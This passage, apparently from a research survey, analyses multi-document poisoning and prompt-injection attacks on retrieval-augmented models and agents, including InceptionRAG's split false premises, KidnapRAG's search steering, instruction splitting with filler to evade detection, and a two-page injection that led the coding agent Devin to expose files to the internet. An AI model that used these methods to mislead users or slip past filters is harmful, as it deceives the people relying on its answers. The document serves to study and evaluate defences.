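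| AuthChain: document retrieved | 98% | 91% | 94% |
| AuthChain: perplexity | 31.0 | 42.8 | 26.4 |
| One PoisonedRAG passage: perplexity | 52.3 | 83.5 | 73.8 |

Claimed authority matters most when correct documents outnumber false ones. In a separate test with 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, three quarters of the documents in the context were correct. Plain false documents misled GPT-4o on 2.5% of the questions, but adding claims of authority raised this to 46.1%.

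The researchers also tested the chain of evidence and the authority text separately. With GPT-4 on MS MARCO, the chain alone succeeded on 49% of questions, the authority text alone on 48% and the full document on 84%. If these had been two planted documents, they would on average be far from subset-minimal, because each works about half the time without the other. An evaluator might still have called them a joint attack because they did so much better together. Some individual questions may have needed both parts, but the averages can't show this.

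AuthChain was also less effective when three rounds of related conversation came before the question. Its success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS MARCO and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. Chang and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have given the model evidence for the correct answer.

AuthChain, the attack that relied on invented citations, also did less well in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues. With GPT-4o, its success rates were 21 to 46 percentage points lower than in the original study. The limit of 100 words per document and the different choice of questions may explain part of the gap. Across all three question sets, its success rate averaged 73.9% on four cheaper models and 49.3% on four stronger ones. Stronger models may be better at rejecting invented authorities that contradict what they learned in training.

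### Is it worth splitting the claim?

A single document is easier for an attacker to plant than a set. Zhurekbay and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph or create one web page, but can't count on controlling several coordinated documents. Lu and colleagues likewise treat insertions as a limited resource. Adding documents makes it more likely that one is retrieved, but uses up more of the attacker's access.

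The text may also take more work to produce. AuthChain needs only 1.3 rounds of checking and revision on average, and no queries to the system under attack. Zhang and colleagues needed about 42 queries to that system per question, mostly to find wording that made their pair outweigh the genuine documents. Some of those queries may be specific to their method, because a more persuasive pair might not need them.

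Researchers disagree about whether one planted document is easier to notice than several. Chang and colleagues consider several less stealthy, while Zhang and colleagues consider one less stealthy because it contains the whole false claim. They have different signs of an attack in mind. A defender who monitors edits is more likely to notice several additions on one subject, while a defender who reads retrieved documents one at a time is more likely to notice a complete false answer. Lu and colleagues don't assume that every system detects repeated insertions.

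Zhang and colleagues' results don't show whether splitting the premises across documents helps the attacker, because they compared their pair with PoisonedRAG and two attacks that use instructions, but not with AuthChain. To find out what splitting adds, an evaluator should also test a single document containing the same premises. If that document works as well and passes the same filters, the attacker has gained nothing from the split.

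A subset-minimal set is more fragile than a single misleading document, because it fails if any one of its documents is deleted or missed by the search. So the main reason to use such a set is to get past checks on individual documents. If the system has no such checks, a single document is usually the better attack.

### Real attackers want spare copies

This fragility is the basis of the main objection to the requirement. An attacker who wants reliable results will plant spare copies of each premise. That set isn't minimal, because the attack survives the loss of a copy. An evaluator who accepts only minimal sets would therefore reject the attacks most likely to succeed in practice and study weaker ones instead. A defence might also do well against minimal sets only because removing any one document stops the attack, and then fail against an attacker who plants every premise five times.

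Zhang and colleagues provide evidence for the objection. Their attack generally succeeded more often when they added more false premises like the one about the Olympics, more documents linking the premise to the question, or more complete pairs. The rise from 84% to 97% on MS MARCO, mentioned earlier, came from planting five premises with a single link. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the attack already succeeded more than 91% of the time with a single pair, so there was little room for improvement.

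Better retrieval probably explains only part of the 13-point gain. Both documents of a single pair already reached the prompt for 95% of MS MARCO questions. If retrieval worked equally well in this experiment, fixing its failures could add at most about five points. The rest may come from repetition, which can make a premise more believable, or from the loss of genuine documents, since six planted documents leave room for only four genuine ones in a ten-document prompt, compared with eight when two are planted.

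The objection is right about what attackers want. An evaluator who tested a defence only on minimal sets would probably overestimate how well it works.

### Minimal sets inside a redundant one

But an evaluator doesn't have to discard a redundant set. It is possible to describe the set by listing the minimal sets inside it. Suppose the attacker plants two versions of a premise, A1 and A2, and one link, B. The attack works whenever the model has the link and at least one version of the premise:

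| Planted documents shown | Result |
|---|---|
| None | fails |
| A1, A2 or B alone | fails |
| A1 and A2 | fails |
| A1 and B | works |
| A2 and B | works |
| A1, A2 and B | works |

The full set isn't minimal, but it contains two minimal sets, {A1, B} and {A2, B}. B belongs to both, so removing B alone stops the attack. Removing only A1 or only A2 leaves one of these sets intact, so a defender who can't find B has to remove both versions of the premise.

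Epidemiologists describe the causes of disease in the same way, using Rothman's model from the previous section. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives the example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water isn't sufficient to cause cholera, because other factors have to be present. But it is necessary if it is part of every set of factors that leads to the disease. B is likewise necessary but not sufficient.

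The list of minimal sets also prevents a mistake that the leave-one-out test can cause. B doesn't mislead the model on its own, but an evaluator who used only that test might conclude that it does and that the premises A1 and A2 are unnecessary, because removing either premise changes nothing while removing B has an effect. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, describe this problem in studies of disease. If a person has acquired two complete sets of causes, removing one wouldn't have prevented the illness, so a real cause can appear to have no effect.

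We can also use the minimal sets to see where spare copies help the attacker. The next table again assumes that each document arrives independently with probability 0.7.

| Planted documents | Minimal sets | At least one complete pair arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One premise, one link | 1 | 49% |
| Two premises, one link | 2 | 64% |
| Five premises, one link | 5 | 70% |
| Two premises, two links | 4 | 83% |
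| Five premises, five links | 25 | 99.5% |

With only one link, the probability can't exceed 70%, however many copies of the premise the attacker plants. Four documents with two links are more effective than six with one. An evaluator who knew only that the attack was redundant couldn't have predicted this.

### Where the description falls short

A list of minimal sets fully describes a redundant attack only if adding a document never weakens the attack. In the example of the three announcements about OpenAI's CEO, {A} is a minimal set, but A and B together do not mislead the model. In such cases, the evaluator has to report the result for every combination.

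Minimality also doesn't rule out repetition. Any two of the three news reports that name Tim Cook form a subset-minimal set, although they make the same claim. Testing extra versions of a document can help show whether an attack relies on repetition. In the example above, A1 and A2 fail together, so repeating the premise isn't enough and the attack also requires the link. If two versions of the same document succeed, the attack may rely only on repetition.

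Minimality is a requirement on evidence and doesn't predict what attackers will do. An evaluator who claims that documents mislead only in combination has to find at least one set among them that misleads while every smaller subset of it fails, and check that no single document misleads on its own. To estimate how dangerous the attack is, the evaluator should add as many copies as an attacker could realistically plant.

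## How is a false conclusion split across documents?

An attacker can plant the premises of a false conclusion in separate documents and leave the model to draw the conclusion. The World Cup pair from earlier illustrates one such attack, InceptionRAG, by Zhang and colleagues. InceptionRAG succeeds on more than 80% of questions, but much of that success depends on text that the attacker adds to the premises. Other multi-document attacks split something else, such as a search path or an instruction.

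### The stand-in and the link

The attacker starts with a question and a target answer, then picks a stand-in of the same type as the question's subject. To make the model answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, for example, the attacker uses the 2016 Olympic Games as the stand-in. One planted document contains a false claim about the stand-in (Argentina won), and the other links the two events (the same team won both).

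Let t be the thing the question is about, s the stand-in and a the target answer. V(x) is the property that the question asks for, in this case the winner of x. The argument is then:

- First document: V(s) = a
- Second document: V(t) = V(s)
- Conclusion, which neither document states: V(t) = a

Zhang and colleagues write the second premise as an equivalence between the two things, but the conclusion follows even if they share only the relevant property, as when two different tournaments have the same winner. The attacker can therefore choose from many stand-ins, since almost any two films could have the same release year and any two people the same birthplace.

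The first document contains the answer but attaches it to the wrong event, while the second is about the right event but doesn't contain the answer. The model has to connect the two documents, which may be why the attack worked less often on small models.

A chain could also be longer, though each extra link would add another step for the model. With two stand-ins, the attacker would need three documents, one for the false fact and two for the links. Zhang and colleagues tested only chains with a single stand-in.

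### What a fact-checker would find

Both premises of the World Cup example are false, so a fact-checker could catch either one without knowing the target answer. In the paper's version of the first document, Argentina beat Chile in the 2016 Olympic final, but neither country reached the men's or women's football final that year. The premise linking the Olympic title to the 2018 World Cup is also false, because neither Olympic champion, Brazil's men or Germany's women, won that World Cup.

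The checks require looking up facts that the user didn't ask about. Checking the first document requires the Olympic result. Checking the link requires both results, one of which is the answer to the user's question. A system that could reliably look up that answer elsewhere would hardly need the retrieved documents.

The paper's other examples are harder to check. One question asks how many episodes the fourth season of the TV series *Chicago Fire* has. The stand-in is *Seattle Fire*, an invented series whose fourth season supposedly has 26 episodes, and the link is a claim that the two seasons are equally long. The model answered "26". Another question asks for the most expensive time to visit Punta Cana, a resort in the Dominican Republic. The stand-in is Puerto Plata, a real city in the same country.

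| Question about | Stand-in | Check of the false fact | Check of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2018 World Cup | 2016 Olympic Games | Contradicted by the results | Contradicted by the results |
| Episodes in a season of *Chicago Fire* | *Seattle Fire*, an invented series | No record of the series | No record of the series |
| Most expensive time in Punta Cana | Puerto Plata | Travel prices might contradict it | May well be true |

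When the stand-in is invented, the outcome depends on how the checker treats claims it can neither confirm nor refute. If it accepts them, both documents about *Seattle Fire* pass. If it rejects them, it stops the attack but also throws out genuine documents on obscure subjects, including most of a company's internal records.

The premises aren't always as cleanly separated as in the World Cup example. One HotpotQA question asks which country of origin the animated series *House of Cosbys* shares with Bill Cosby. The stand-in for Cosby is an invented comedian. But the first document says that this comedian and *House of Cosbys* have Canada in common, which gives a false origin for *House of Cosbys* itself. That document might mislead the model without the link, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a run with either document alone.

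### Chains that borrow a premise

InceptionRAG plants both premises, but an attacker can also plant only one and rely on genuine documents for the rest, as in Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge attack.

An earlier example comes from systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them. *RAG Safety* (2025) gives the question "Which country is the movie Manchester By The Sea filmed in?" The attacker inserts a single connection between Manchester and England. The system then follows the connections from the film to Manchester, to England, and to the wrong answer, the United Kingdom.

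The film takes its name from the Massachusetts town where the crew shot it. The inserted fact is true of the English city of Manchester, so someone who checked it alone might accept it. The fact misleads because the chain treats two places with similar names as one. This makes it harder to catch than the false Olympic result, but it works only if the graph already contains the other steps.

Planting both premises gives the attacker more control. The attacker can write the two documents to fit each other, and the method works even for questions on which no genuine document contains a usable premise. However, the attacker must get two planted documents into the prompt instead of one.

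### Two planted documents among ten

Zhang and colleagues tested InceptionRAG on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The model received ten documents per question, at most two of them planted and the rest genuine. In the main experiment, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions from Natural Questions, 90.3% from HotpotQA and 83.3% from MS MARCO.

The researchers counted a success whenever the response contained the target answer or a paraphrase of it. Dahal and Xiong found that this kind of count can be far too high, but that seems to have been a minor problem here. In a separate check, text matching gave success rates of 92%, 86% and 80% on the three question sets, and human readers gave 87%, 88% and 80%. The prompt asked for a short final answer, which left the model little room to discuss a claim it didn't accept.

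For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also planted two PoisonedRAG passages, which state the false answer directly. These succeeded on 32.3%, 76.2% and 51.3% of questions. The paper's ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of an attack at a time, don't support the idea that models believe a conclusion more readily when they have to work it out.

### How much of the success comes from the chain?

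In the full attack, Zhang and colleagues supplement the two premises with text that either asserts a document's authority or directs the model to make the inference. They try different versions of this text on each question, stopping when one works or after 25 queries. The table shows success rates on Gemini 2.0 Flash, in per cent, with and without these additions.

| What the attacker plants | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
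|---|---|---|---|
| Two PoisonedRAG passages | 32.3 | 76.2 | 51.3 |
| The two premises alone | 42.0 | 66.0 | 40.0 |
| Premises with randomly chosen added text | 50.0 | 73.0 | 41.3 |
| Premises with one optimised text for all questions | 50.0 | 65.0 | 22.0 |
| Premises with added text adapted to each question | 88.0 | 90.3 | 83.3 |

The premises alone did better than the direct claims on Natural Questions and worse on the other two sets. The researchers also ran the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Grok 4 Fast. Averaged over all three models and question sets, the premises alone succeeded on 46% of questions and the PoisonedRAG passages on 49%, so splitting the claim did not make it much more or less persuasive.

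On average, splitting a claim across two documents made the attack only slightly less effective, even though the model had to connect the documents and rely on both instead of one. If a system's filters catch direct false answers but miss the premises, splitting the claim could be worthwhile for an attacker even without any added text.

The added text raises the success rate from 46% to an average of about 85% in the full attack, mainly because it is adapted to each question. A single optimised text averaged 48% across the three models, slightly less than the 50% for randomly chosen text. The paper credits the optimisation with a "dramatic performance leap", but bases this on results from the full attack, which includes the repeated tries.

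With the same text for every question, the attack succeeded on only 22% of MS MARCO questions. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that 51.9% of the full attack's successes on MS MARCO came on the first try, before any adaptation, which would be about 43% of all questions. Even 43% is barely above the rate for the premises alone.

Repeated tries can greatly raise an attack's success rate. Suppose the first version of an attack works on 50% of questions, and each new version has an independent 5% chance of working on each remaining question. After 24 more tries, the attack will have worked on 85% of questions. The actual versions must have worked more often than in this example, because successful attacks on Gemini needed only 1.7 to 4.1 queries on average, depending on the question set.

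Neither ablation compares the chain with a direct false claim given the same added text and the same number of tries, so neither shows whether the chain itself adds anything. AuthChain, which relies on claimed authority, suggests that a direct claim would benefit too.

The added text also makes the documents less plausible, because ordinary documents rarely contain text that directs a model's reasoning. Such text is closer to an injected instruction than to false evidence. The version of InceptionRAG without such text, which succeeds on 40% to 66% of questions, therefore fits the idea of harmless-looking premises better than the version with the headline rates.

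The premises alone succeeded most often on HotpotQA for all three models. Its questions usually require facts from two articles, so the retrieved documents may contain only part of the correct answer. On the other two datasets, a single genuine document often answers the question, so the model may be less likely to work through a chain of premises. PoisonedRAG's direct claims also succeeded most often on HotpotQA, so the reason probably isn't that its questions prompt the model to look for chains of reasoning.

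### KidnapRAG: steering a search

A search agent can look for more information when a document seems doubtful, which gives it a chance to recover from a false claim. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, describe an attack that tries to prevent this by controlling what the agent searches for next. It uses planted documents with three roles:

- A document that matches the agent's first search and sends it towards a different topic.
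- One or more documents that give the agent a reason to keep searching on that topic.
- A final document that supplies the target response.

In one example, the user asks whether two plants are both orchids. The first planted document disputes one of the plant names and refers to an invented person. The agent searches for that person, and the results lead it through several more searches to the final document. Because the person doesn't exist, no genuine documents compete with the planted ones. There were also no genuine documents about the made-up concept that fooled AI search tools within a week.

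The first document leads to the retrieval of the next, but it isn't a premise, because nothing in it makes the target response more likely to be true. The last document contains the target response outright, in the orchid example as an instruction to output it, and the attack never succeeded when the researchers removed it. A filter that reads each document separately can therefore find a complete malicious instruction, which it couldn't do with the World Cup pair.

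Choi and colleagues also used a different kind of target. It was one harmful response, whose wording they withheld, and it was unrelated to orchids or any other subject the user asked about. Because the response was the same for every question, they could reuse the later documents. An attacker who wants a believable wrong answer would have to write a new ending for each question.

The researchers tested two agent designs, with two models each, on three sets of questions that require several facts. KidnapRAG produced the target response for 23% to 78% of questions. PoisonedRAG, with the same number of planted documents per search, never exceeded 10%. Part of that gap may come from the target response, because PoisonedRAG was designed to support a plausible wrong answer rather than an unrelated response.

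In these tests, the attacker could see the agent's searches and write the first document to match them. Some commercial services show their searches to users. When Choi and colleagues hid the searches from the attacker for one of the agent designs, the attack still succeeded on 23% to 38% of questions.

Adding more documents didn't always make the attack more successful. With the model QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, the success rate was 26% with one middle document, 51% with three and 31% with four. The main HotpotQA results use whichever number worked best for each model. The shortcut of testing only the sets with one document removed assumes that adding a planted document never weakens an attack, and the drop from three middle documents to four is a reason to doubt that.

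### Splitting an instruction

Attackers can also divide an instruction into parts. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used list of security risks for language models, calls this payload splitting. Its example is a résumé that contains several pieces of a malicious prompt. When a model evaluates the résumé, the pieces together lead it to recommend the candidate regardless of their qualifications. All the pieces are in one document here, but the same method can work across several.

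*Divide and Inject* tested attacks on agents that work with email, GitHub and Slack. The attacker wants the agent to take an unauthorised action, such as sending out a confidential report, and splits the instruction into fragments. One fragment might contain the action and the other the recipient. A third piece of text, the cue, tells the agent to find the fragments, combine them and act on the result.

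The split attack succeeded in an average of 61.4% of cases across seven models, compared with 32.8% for a similar attack that left the instruction whole. The researchers refined both attacks through repeated trials on the target model. A split attack without this refinement succeeded in 5.1% of cases.

As with InceptionRAG, the headline comparison doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone. The split version also surrounded the fragments with about 8,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of a word), while the whole instruction had none. The researchers separated the two changes on the four models with the largest gains:

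| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Splitting the instruction without adding filler made the attack fail completely, and adding filler without splitting made it slightly weaker. The attack improved only when the two were combined, perhaps because a model easily recognises the two halves of a malicious instruction when they are close together. These were the models on which the attack improved most, so the effect is probably smaller on others.

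In the main experiment, both fragments were in the same retrieved content. When the researchers put them in separate tool outputs, which is closer to a set of documents, the attack's average success rate across all seven models was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. With the longer filler, the rate was 96.3% on Ministral 3 14B, 3.7% on Qwen 3.6 27B and zero on GPT-5.6 Luna. In this version, the researchers also repeated each fragment three times and added an opening text that encouraged the model to connect related information.

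The cue makes this case different from a chained set. The two World Cup premises imply the conclusion, so a model that accepts both has a reason to answer "Argentina" even if nobody tells it to combine them. The halves of an instruction don't imply anything, so without the cue, a model that reads "send the report" in one place and a recipient's name in another may have no reason to join them, let alone obey the result. In a test on four models, the cue never worked without the fragments, but it is still an instruction to the model, so a detector can look for it.

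This difference is less clear for the full version of InceptionRAG, because some of its added text also instructs the model to combine the documents. A test of whether a model will combine false facts unprompted has to use the premises without that text.

An agent doesn't always need a cue if one document can send it to the next. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a documented attack on Devin, a coding agent. Instructions on one web page told Devin to make its files available through a local web server and then visit a second page. Instructions on the second page told it to open that server to the internet and reveal the address. The attacker needed both pages to get the files, but each contained a complete and fairly suspicious instruction. In that respect, the attack is more like KidnapRAG than like splitting one sentence between two documents.

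A split claim also needs different safeguards from a split instruction. An operator can limit which actions an agent may take, so that a split instruction to send out a report fails even if the model puts it together correctly. But Chang, Nikolić and colleagues point out that such limits don't ensure that an answer is correct. If a user asks for the total of an invoice and the agent reports $50 instead of $500, it has taken no forbidden action. Nor do these limits stop a false conclusion drawn from two planted premises, because the agent does what the user asked but gets the answer wrong.

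## How can documents mislead together without forming a logical chain?

Planted documents can mislead a model without containing the premises of a false conclusion. They can do this by accumulation, where each document makes the target answer slightly more likely until the model has read enough of them to accept it. They can also contain only true statements and mislead the model through the choice and order of facts. In both cases the target answer doesn't follow from the documents, so a fact-checker may find no false premise.

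The success rate of such a set often rises gradually as the attacker adds documents, which makes it hard to decide whether the set misleads only as a whole.

### Five documents with different roles

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (September 2026), Pereira and colleagues spread the support for a target answer over five documents, each about 120 words long and written in the neutral style of a reference work. By default, about 80% of the text is ordinary background, which leaves 19 to 29 words in each document for the attack. Each document has a different role, and none mentions the correct answer. The examples in the table are invented.

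| Role | What the document does | Example for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" |
|---|---|---|
| Selective framing | Stresses details that make the target answer more plausible | OpenAI's board wanted someone who had run a large hardware company. |
| Semantic bridging | Connects the question to ideas associated with the target answer | Apple and OpenAI have worked together since ChatGPT came to the iPhone. |
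| Boundary blurring | Makes the correct answer and the target answer harder to tell apart | Reports about who runs OpenAI have differed. |
| Presupposition | Treats the target answer as known background | Since Tim Cook's move to OpenAI, Apple has reorganised its management. |
| Light claim insertion | Gives the most explicit support for the target answer | Tim Cook leads OpenAI. |

The first three examples would hardly mislead a model on their own. The last one states the target answer, much as a PoisonedRAG passage does, but with more padding. It may mislead the model by itself, in which case the other four only strengthen its effect or do nothing.

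### What made the attack more successful

Pereira and colleagues tested all 108 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three numbers of retrieved documents, three database arrangements and two models. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from MS MARCO. They fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each setting changes the attack success rate when the others stay the same.

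| Change in the system or attack | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Planting documents in both of two databases instead of one | +11.0 |
| Answering with gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| Retrieving five documents instead of two | +7.6 |
| Retrieving through links between related documents instead of by keyword | −6.4 |
| Adding a second database without planted documents | −8.4 |

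The second database was a copy of the first, so it gave the retriever more genuine texts to choose from but no new facts. If the attacker plants documents in both databases, the genuine and planted texts both double and the two effects nearly cancel, for a net change of +2.6 points (−8.4 + 11.0) compared with a single poisoned database. The balance between genuine and planted texts therefore seems to matter more than the number of planted texts.

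Pereira and colleagues see the gain from retrieving five documents as a sign of accumulation, because more planted documents can then reach the model together. But the same change made it 14.1 points more likely that at least one planted document was retrieved. If a single document misled the model in about half of those extra cases, that would explain the whole 7.6-point gain. The study's retrieval measure records whether any planted document was retrieved, not how many, so it can't separate the two explanations.

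The paper also doesn't test smaller planted sets. When the system retrieves only two documents, the model gets at most two of the five planted documents from one database, but they could be any two, and the number of genuine documents also changes. The most useful additional tests would be the explicit document alone and the other four without it. If the explicit document alone succeeds about as often as the full set, the attack needs only that document and the other four add little. If both tests fail, the documents probably depend on each other, although some of the four could still be unnecessary.

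### How visible is a planted document?

Pereira and colleagues argue that their attack is harder to notice than direct poisoning, and they measure this with the sentence score described earlier. A sentence can get up to 80 points for naming the target answer and connecting it to the question, up to 20 for instructions, and up to 10 each for unsupported claims of authority and repeated keywords. It gets another 10 if it names both the target answer and the correct one, and another 20 if it follows a suspicious sentence, even if it doesn't name the target answer itself. A sentence with at least 70 points counts as poisoned.

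The score for a whole document combines the share of poisoned sentences p, the average sentence score m and the highest sentence score x:

document score = 45p + 0.35m + 0.20x

A document below 30 counts as normal, and one at 70 or above as strongly poisoned, with two grades in between.

Suppose a 120-word document has six sentences, one of which says that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI. That sentence gets 80 points, the next one gets 20 for following it, and the other four get none. Then p is 1/6, m is 16.7 and x is 80, so the document scores 7.5 + 5.8 + 16 = 29.3. It counts as normal even though it states the false answer outright.

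Most of the text that Pereira and colleagues planted counted as normal, a far larger share than in a direct attack. But a document can get a low score simply because enough harmless text surrounds its false claim. A low score therefore doesn't show that the claim is missing, or that a filter looking for false answers would let the document through.

### Different support for the same answer

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also gives planted documents different roles, but requires each one to support the target answer by itself. In a set of five, four argue for that answer in different styles and with different reasons. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming it, then reports a later check that favours the target answer.

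Chen and colleagues compared sets of the same size with and without the doubting document to measure what it adds. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three models, two question sets, and nine systems, eight of which had a defence. A response counts as a success only if it contains the target answer and not the correct one.

| Planted documents | All argue directly | One casts doubt |
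|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 60.4 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 64.7 |

Three documents, including one that expressed doubt, worked slightly better than five that all argued directly, so what a document contributes can matter more than how many there are. In both columns, the success rate rises by a few points with each added document, without a sudden jump at any size.

It is less clear that varied documents persuade a model better than repeated ones. On HotpotQA, with no access to the retriever, the attack had an average success rate of 67.4% across all nine systems, compared with 53.4% for PoisonedRAG. But in the system without a defence, both succeeded on about 90% of questions. The biggest gains came against defences that look for groups of similar texts or unusual wording. Variety clearly helped the documents get past some filters, but success rates near 90% without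 a defence left little room to see whether it also made them more convincing.

### False premises spread over a conversation

Accumulation can also happen in a stored conversation. A chat model has no memory between messages, so the application saves the earlier turns and resends them with each new message. Anyone who can edit the saved text can change what the model reads. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) spread a false premise over several fragments of such a history, each of which looked harmless, in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*.

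Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the false premise 19.5% of the time with three fragments and 34.1% with ten, and the rate with six was in between. GLM-4.5-Air adopted it 17.7% of the time with six fragments. Checks that examined the fragments one by one flagged none of them. A second attack, which used forged reasoning instead of scattered fragments, had no effect on either model, so spreading a falsehood out doesn't always work.

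The increase is modest, since the odds of adoption roughly doubled while the number of fragments more than tripled. Some of the difference could also be due to chance. Giovanny and colleagues call the runs with three and ten fragments exploratory, and each had only 20 sessions. Twenty sessions can't produce a rate of 19.5%, so the figures must count individual turns, and turns from the same conversation aren't independent.

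Also, the comparison is a subset test only if the three fragments were selected from the ten. Three fragments written to convey the whole premise could each contain more information than three taken from a longer set.

### Arranging true posts

In the Kuleshov effect, named after the Soviet film-maker Lev Kuleshov, viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on the images around it. *Lying with Truths*, by Hu and colleagues, applies this idea to social media posts. Its attack, Generative Montage, places true posts side by side so that a model infers a connection that none of them contains.

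Hu and colleagues built the CoPHEME benchmark from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about news events in 2014 and 2015. It covers the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's absence from public view. It contains 4,950 items of factual evidence and 1,090 rumours that serve as targets.

GPT-4.1-mini plays three roles in the attack:

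- The Writer selects true items and drafts an account that makes the rumour plausible without presenting it as fact.
- The Editor breaks the account into short posts and puts them in order.
- The Director compares the text with the source items and estimates how strongly it suggests the rumour. If the text contains an unsupported addition or isn't suggestive enough, the Director sends it back.

The attacker looks for the ordered selection S of true items that maximises P(H | S), the probability the model assigns to the rumour H after reading S. The attacker can't observe that probability, so it uses the Director's estimate instead. Simulated accounts then publish the posts, about seven per rumour for the Charlie Hebdo event.

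The posts about the Sydney siege described police around the café, people visible through the windows and a count of 13 people. The model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't say that all 13 were hostages.

The model reads rewritten posts instead of the original tweets, so whether the posts are true depends on how well GPT-4.1-mini checks them. Some posts also nearly state the rumour. In the Ottawa example, the target rumour is that the suspect was a convert to Islam, and the draft mentions religious materials and a reported conversion.

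Another problem with that example is that the gunman really was a convert to Islam. CoPHEME's targets include unverified rumours as well as false ones, so a model that accepts a target isn't always wrong. The follow-up paper from November 2026, also by Hu and colleagues, accounts for this by defining success as accepting a claim that the posts don't establish, whether or not the claim is false.

### How often models accepted the rumours

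Hu and colleagues first gave each model the posts without the rumour and had it report its conclusions and its confidence in them. They then showed the model the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it. They repeated this five times per rumour and calculated the share of runs in which the model answered yes. Getting a model to agree with a suggested claim is probably easier than getting it to produce the same claim unprompted, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the success rates of attacks on question answering.

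| Models | Rumours accepted, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku: 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 91.5 / 76.7 / 42.4 |
| GPT-4o: mini, full | 83.1 / 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1: nano, mini, full | 85.5 / 72.7 / 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5: 3B, 7B, 14B | 55.4 / 67.1 / 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled: 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 71.6 / 79.2 / 76.8 |

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The newer Claude models and the larger GPT models accepted fewer, while the larger Qwen models accepted more. None of the models is newer than October 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

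*Lying with Truths* concludes that better reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but the evidence for this is thin. According to the follow-up, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance only on the Charlie Hebdo rumours, by 3.1 points in one small model and 6.8 in another. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the most capable model was the hardest to mislead.

Neither majority voting nor a separate judge model helped much. With a majority vote of five runs, acceptance was 60% to 75%, depending on the model family. A judge model that read the posts and all five reports still accepted 58% to 70%. The five reports all drew on the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

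### How much comes from the arrangement?

A model might accept these rumours because it remembers them, or because it tends to say yes. The follow-up paper includes runs that largely rule this out. On 158 rumours, with instructions to judge only the evidence, three small models gave these answers:

| Share of "true" answers, in per cent | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the posts | 57.2 | 60.3 | 89.0 |
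| With the posts, names replaced by invented ones | 57.2 | 59.1 | 87.8 |
| Without any posts | 0.4 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

The models rarely accepted a rumour without the posts, and changing the names made almost no difference. So the posts caused the models to accept the rumours, but the comparison doesn't show which posts had this effect or whether their order mattered.

Hu and colleagues also tested the attack on the Charlie Hebdo rumours with parts removed. The full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% without the Editor's ordering, 63.5% without the Director's feedback, and 26.8% when a single prompt was used for every step. Most of the effect therefore remains without deliberate ordering, and careful selection and rewriting seem to matter more.

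Even the 7.3-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of ordering, because removing the Editor also changed how the posts were divided and how many times the attack called the model. A cleaner test would shuffle the finished posts without changing their wording.

The follow-up also checks whether the rumour appears in a single post. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each post in 158 misleading feeds and found one that would prove the rumour, if accurate, in only 6.3% of the feeds. In the others, the model that accepted the rumour must have added something to what any one post established. But a post can persuade a model without proving anything, so a single post may still have been enough to mislead it.

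### Narrative overfitting

Hu and colleagues call this failure narrative overfitting. A model reads true fragments, adds a connection that would make them a coherent story, and treats the connection as if the fragments had established it. The name alludes to overfitting in statistics, where a model fits accidental patterns in its data as if they were real.

If a model accepts every document in a chained set, the target answer follows logically. In narrative overfitting it doesn't follow, because the documents leave out one step of the argument and the model supplies it. In the Sydney case, that step is "everyone counted was a hostage". No document states this premise, so a defender can't remove it from the collection.

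A good research assistant should also draw conclusions from scattered facts. To compare sound and unsound conclusions, Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact and relation. When the posts established a conclusion, the three models they tested accepted it in 96% to 100% of runs, including conclusions that took several steps. The models can combine valid evidence, but they often also accept a conclusion when a link is missing.

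The researchers also measured how much each post changed a model's belief when shown alone, and how widely these effects varied within a feed. Among the real news events, the effects varied more in misleading feeds than in ordinary ones. In the artificial worlds, however, they varied at least as much in feeds with a well-supported conclusion as in misleading feeds. Removing documents to test whether an answer depends on several of them together has the same limitation, because a correct answer drawn from several good sources also depends on them together.

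### False evidence for an open claim

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, studied nearly the reverse case, in which the evidence is invented and the model is given the false claim from the start. They used real news articles from eight subject areas to produce 4,800 false claims, each with a set of made-up supporting evidence. One model role drafts the evidence, another checks it for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrites the text to remove those conflicts.

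The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). On average, the invented evidence raised the rating by 93.0%. These are the ratings from GPT-5:

| Evidence shown | Obvious falsehoods | Partly true claims | Subtle distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
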